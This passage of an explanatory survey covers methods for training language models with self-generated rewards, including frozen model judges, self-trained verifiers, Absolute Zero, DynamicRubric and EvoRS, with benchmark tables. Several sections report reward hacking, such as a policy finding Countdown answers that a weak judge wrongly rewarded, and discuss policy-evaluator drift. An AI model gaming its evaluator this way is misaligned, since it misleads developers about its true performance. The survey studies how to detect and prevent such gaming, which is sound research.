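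The method still depends on outside information. People wrote the problems, each of which has a short answer that a program can extract and compare. Deciding when to stop training also requires some known correct answers. Majority voting wouldn't work for a novel or a slide deck, since no two attempts would match.

### A frozen copy as the judge

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used a model judge instead of a vote. The policy and the judge both started as Qwen2.5-7B, but only the policy changed during training. The judge received the problem and the policy's final answer, without any explanation that might influence its verdict.

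They began with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. With three of the four judging prompts they tried, the policy found answers that the judge wrongly rewarded, and its rewards rose above those a program checking the arithmetic would have given. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, much as it did when the program supplied the reward.

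The judge never received a correct solution, but the researchers had revised its prompt to reduce false positives and used the program to measure how each version performed. In a field without such a program, they would probably have had to label attempts to find the weak prompts.

Next, they had the model write 9,000 variants of questions from the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition. The model solved these for practice while the frozen copy judged its solutions. The policy's exam score rose to 43%, which the researchers describe as an 8% improvement. GPT-4o scored 42%.

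The exam has only 20 questions, so each is worth five points, and the policy had practised on variants of them. This makes the result weak evidence that the policy improved at integration in general. Progress also levelled off, which Simonds and colleagues attribute to the frozen judge.

However, a judge doesn't have to be better at the task than the policy. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger version of the Qwen model improved from 50% to 67% on the same exam, far above GPT-4o's 42%. On a simpler set of integrals with known answers, the original Qwen judge had false positive and false negative rates of about 10% each, and the policy still improved. That fits Rad and colleagues' model, since those rates would give a J of about 0.8.

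Simonds and colleagues also suggest giving the judge tools that the policy lacks. The policy might have to design an algorithm by reasoning alone, while the judge could run it on many inputs. This would widen the gap by letting the judge gather new evidence.

### Teaching a judge with reference solutions

An answer key can show a judge that a solution is wrong without showing where the reasoning failed. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start from the observation that a model finds errors more easily when it can compare an attempt with a reference solution. Their method trains a judge to find the same errors without the reference:

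1. The policy attempts a problem.
2. A copy of the model receives the attempt and the reference solution. It acts as the teacher, giving a verdict and written feedback.
3. Another copy, the student, receives only the problem and the attempt. Training moves its output probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The student also earns a reward when its verdict matches the answer key.

In use, the student criticises an attempt and the policy revises it, repeating until the student accepts the attempt or 20 rounds have passed. Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that it solved in fewer than 20% of attempts. By the last round, it solved 20.6% of them with an untrained judge and 27.4% with the trained one. On the problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, the trained judge roughly doubled accuracy, but only to 5.5%. The gains were larger in science, where accuracy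 on the hardest questions rose from 1.5% without a judge to 21.0% with one.

Training the judge on verdicts alone helped only slightly, so learning to explain errors seems to account for much of the benefit. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's verdicts with correct ones and varied only the feedback. On the easier mathematics problems, the untrained judge's feedback raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with just stating that the solution appeared to be wrong. The trained judge's feedback added another 3.2 points.

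They then took a policy that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it with the judge's feedback available between attempts. Its accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of extra ordinary training produced no gain.

In this experiment, the policy received a reward only when its final answer matched the key, so misleading the judge would not have increased its reward. This avoids the failure that Simonds and colleagues found with weak prompts.

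Reference solutions improved first-attempt accuracy only slightly. Without them, when the policy used feedback from an untrained copy of itself, its average first-attempt accuracy across both groups of problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained judge. After 20 rounds of revision the gap was wider, with accuracy at 39.4% with the untrained copy and 43.3% with the trained judge. The version without reference solutions still needed the answer key for its reward.

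### Self-written tasks and a code executor

In Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the model also writes the tasks. As Shafayat and colleagues describe it, the model generates programming problems of suitable difficulty, solves them and trains on the results. A code executor, a program that runs other programs, checks the solutions.

Suppose a model writes a short program that reverses a list and removes duplicates, then sets itself the task of predicting the output for 3, 1, 3. Running the program gives 3, 1. Even if the model predicts the wrong output, the executor returns the correct one because it follows the rules of the programming language, which the model can't change by giving consistent answers. A model that gave the same answer to every such task would fail most of them.

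The executor can't test whether a task is worth learning. A pointless program also has a correct output, so a model could collect easy rewards by writing trivial tasks unless something controlled their difficulty. People also have to choose programming as the subject, because few other fields have an evaluator that can score a newly invented task without an answer key.

### DynamicRubric

For open-ended work, where no executor can score the attempts, developers have begun to revise rubrics during training. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent, addresses a weakness of fixed rubrics. As a policy improves, its attempts may all meet general criteria such as clarity. They then receive equal scores, so GRPO makes no update.

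DynamicRubric uses three models: the policy, a rubric writer and a verifier that applies the rubric. The first two started as copies of Qwen3-8B, and the verifier doesn't change. Each round has two stages:

1. The policy writes eight attempts at each prompt. The rubric writer reads them and produces weighted yes-or-no criteria, which the verifier applies. Training rewards the writer for criteria that separate the attempts and for rankings that agree with a set of answers ranked in advance.
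2. The rubric writer stops changing. It writes a new rubric for each new group of attempts, and GRPO trains the policy on the resulting scores.

Revisions happen on a schedule, so nobody has to detect a fault first. The rubric can change from one group to the next without causing problems for GRPO, which compares attempts only within a group.

The separation reward is the weighted average of s(1 − s) over the criteria, where s is the share of attempts that meet a given criterion. Before weighting, a criterion that four of eight attempts meet adds 0.25, one that a single attempt meets adds 0.11, and one that all eight meet adds nothing. This reward doesn't distinguish good criteria from bad ones. "Includes a safety warning" and "omits the safety warning" would add the same amount, because they split the attempts into the same two groups.

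The missing direction comes from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. The rubric writer never sees these answers. The verifier scores them using the writer's criteria, and the writer gets a higher reward when the scores follow the known order. Nectar was built for training with AI feedback, so the rankings probably reflect a model's preferences more than people's.

Policies trained this way did better than those trained on fixed rubrics from a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters:

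| Benchmark | Untrained policy | Fixed rubrics | DynamicRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 9.0 | 15.7 | 21.0 |
| WildBench | 16.4 | 25.2 | 30.7 |
| WritingBench | 57.8 | 61.6 | 64.3 |

A model judge produced all these scores, and a second judge also ranked DynamicRubric first on every benchmark. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from revision, because DynamicRubric's writer could also read the attempts before choosing criteria.

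A separate experiment better isolates the effect of revising the evaluator. After one round, the researchers continued training the policy with either the old rubric writer or one updated on the policy's latest attempts. The policy scored higher on all four benchmarks with the updated writer. When the researchers instead kept training the writer on attempts from the original policy, its judgements sometimes got worse.

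Tencent now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric to answer questions in WeChat's search service. In a test with users, searches, time spent and positive behaviours all showed statistically significant increases, but Tencent didn't publish their sizes. People may spend more time on an answer for reasons other than its quality, so this is limited evidence about the evaluator. Training with DynamicRubric also takes three times as many GPU hours as training with a simple rule-based reward.

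### EvoRS

Better criteria may not be enough if the scoring method is flawed. A judge might detect invented statistics in a report and still score it highly for its other qualities. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a model revise the criteria, how the judge scores them and how the scores are combined. The evaluator is a graph in which some nodes score an attempt and others add up, limit or cancel those scores.

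Every five updates, the system considers a revision:

1. A designer, which is an AI agent, examines recent attempts and the score from each node. It looks for reward hacking, problems that no criterion covers, and scores too similar to guide training.
2. If the evidence points to a particular fault, the designer proposes several limited changes. It might replace a score for factual support with a penalty for unsupported claims. Otherwise, the evaluator stays the same.
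3. The system scores the same recorded attempts with the current evaluator and each proposed version.
4. It adopts the version that best corrects the fault while preserving the scores of sound attempts and useful differences between answers to the same prompt. If none is an improvement, it keeps the current evaluator.
5. It records the outcome to guide later proposals.

Qwen3.5-27B, a model separate from the designer, scores the attempts of a 4-billion-parameter policy. The evaluator starts as a single general rubric.

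Li and colleagues trained policies for writing and for roleplay, in which a model plays a character over several turns. Three other models judged the final results. The researchers also counted patterns they had defined in advance as reward hacking, without revealing those categories to the designer:

| Reward used in training | Writing quality | Roleplay quality | Hacking rate, writing | Hacking rate, roleplay |
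|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Fixed general rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| RLER, which adds criteria during training | 56.2 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| OpenRS, which writes criteria for pairs of answers | 56.4 | 58.6 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The writing scores are close, with EvoRS less than half a point ahead of the best fixed rubric. The roleplay result is much stronger, because every other method left the policy slightly worse than before training. EvoRS also raised the roleplay score of a larger, 8-billion-parameter policy from 64.5 to 66.4, while fixed rubrics for each prompt lowered it to 62.0.

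Replaying recorded attempts is a good way to check whether a revision does what the designer intended, but the designer's diagnosis determines which fault the revision should correct. If the designer mistook an unusual but good style for reward hacking, a revision that penalised that style could pass the test, provided it didn't change the scores of other attempts.

### Does the evaluator need to change or stay fixed?

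DynamicRubric and EvoRS argue that an evaluator has to change with its policy, because the differences that matter among early attempts may disappear later. But a policy and a revisable evaluator could drift together. Unless something outside the loop stayed fixed, scores would then keep rising, and the policy and evaluator would seem to confirm each other.

EvoRS provides the best evidence for revising the evaluator. Li and colleagues trained a new policy from the start, using the final evaluator from an EvoRS run and keeping it fixed. That policy scored 5.1 points lower in roleplay and 0.7 lower in writing than one trained with the changing evaluator. The advantage therefore came partly from changing the evaluator during training, as well as from finding a better one.

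But revising the criteria is not enough on its own. RLER and OpenRS also adapt their criteria to the policy's attempts, and both did worse in roleplay than the fixed rubrics. EvoRS's roleplay score fell by 4.5 points when it could change only its criteria, and by 1.8 points when it no longer had the option of rejecting every proposed change.

Shafayat and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for a fixed evaluator. They rewarded a model for matching its own majority answers, which stayed fixed in one version of the experiment and changed during training in the other. The fixed answers contained no extra knowledge from people, but they made training much more stable because the model could no longer earn a higher reward by changing what counted as correct.

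DynamicRubric seems to count against the need for an anchor, but its test was too limited to settle the matter. Without the ranked answers, the rubric writer's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell only from 58.1% to 56.9%. Without the reward for separating attempts, it fell to 52.7%. However, the attempts all came from the same policy, so the test couldn't produce drift, which would require the policy to learn from the rubrics and then influence the next ones. Shafayat and colleagues' run improved for hundreds of updates before it collapsed, so a short test could easily miss the problem.

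The rubric writer's reward is another reason to expect drift without an anchor. Suppose eight attempts all contain the right medical advice, and four of them use bullet points. A criterion about the advice earns the rubric writer nothing, while one about bullet points earns the maximum. GRPO would then train the policy to use more bullet points or fewer, depending on whether the criterion rewards or penalises them. The ranked answers can prevent this only if their order doesn't happen to favour the same style.

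A fixed evaluator can still be unsafe, as the three Countdown prompts show. A fixed anchor can also become outdated. Once a policy writes better answers than all seven in a ranked list, the ranking may be little help in choosing the best of its new answers. Tencent updates its ranked answers partly for this reason, so that the evaluator can follow changing objectives.

The systems differ mainly in which parts they hold constant:

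| Method | What changes | What the policy can't change | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Policy and accepted answers | The voting rule | Problems with short answers, and some answers to choose a stopping point |
| Self-judged integrals | Policy | The judge and its prompt | Exam questions, and prompt design informed by tests with a program |
| Self-trained verification | Judge first, then policy | The answer key | Answers and reference solutions |
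| Absolute Zero | Policy and tasks | The code executor | The rules of the programming language |
| DynamicRubric | Policy and rubric writer | The verifier and ranked answers | The ranking |
| EvoRS | Policy and most of the evaluator | The grading model and the rules for accepting revisions | A larger grading model and a starting rubric |

The majority-vote method keeps the least fixed, and it is the only one with a documented collapse. Each of the others has at least one component that the policy can't alter by changing its attempts. This suggests that such a component may help prevent collapse, but the experiments used different tasks, models and lengths of training. A direct test would run the same changing evaluator for a long time with and without a fixed component, and have people judge the results.

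For now, the evidence best supports revising the criteria while keeping at least one check independent of the policy. Keeping that check independent matters more than keeping it permanent, since people can replace an outdated check. An executable check is the best choice where one exists, because its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the policy's output is, though the policy can still exploit any gaps in the check.

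### The work left for people

These methods reduce how many attempts people have to label, but people still have several other jobs. Someone has to choose a subject in which self-judgement works, and Song and colleagues' results on trivia and sudoku show that it is hard to predict which subjects those are. Developers can measure the gap before training, but only if they have correct answers for a sample of problems.

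People also supply the independent check. For self-trained verification, they collect reference solutions. For a system like DynamicRubric, they rank answers or decide whether to trust a model's rankings, then replace those answers as the policy improves. A team that uses an evaluator designer has to decide what the designer may change and what counts as an improvement.

Finally, someone has to check the result with a measure the system didn't help create. Li and colleagues defined their categories of reward hacking before comparing methods and hid them from the designer. Simonds and colleagues marked the final integration answers by hand, partly because their program rejected correct answers in the wrong format. Model judges can do some of this work, but Dorner and colleagues' theorem limits how many human labels they can replace once the policy is as accurate as the judge.
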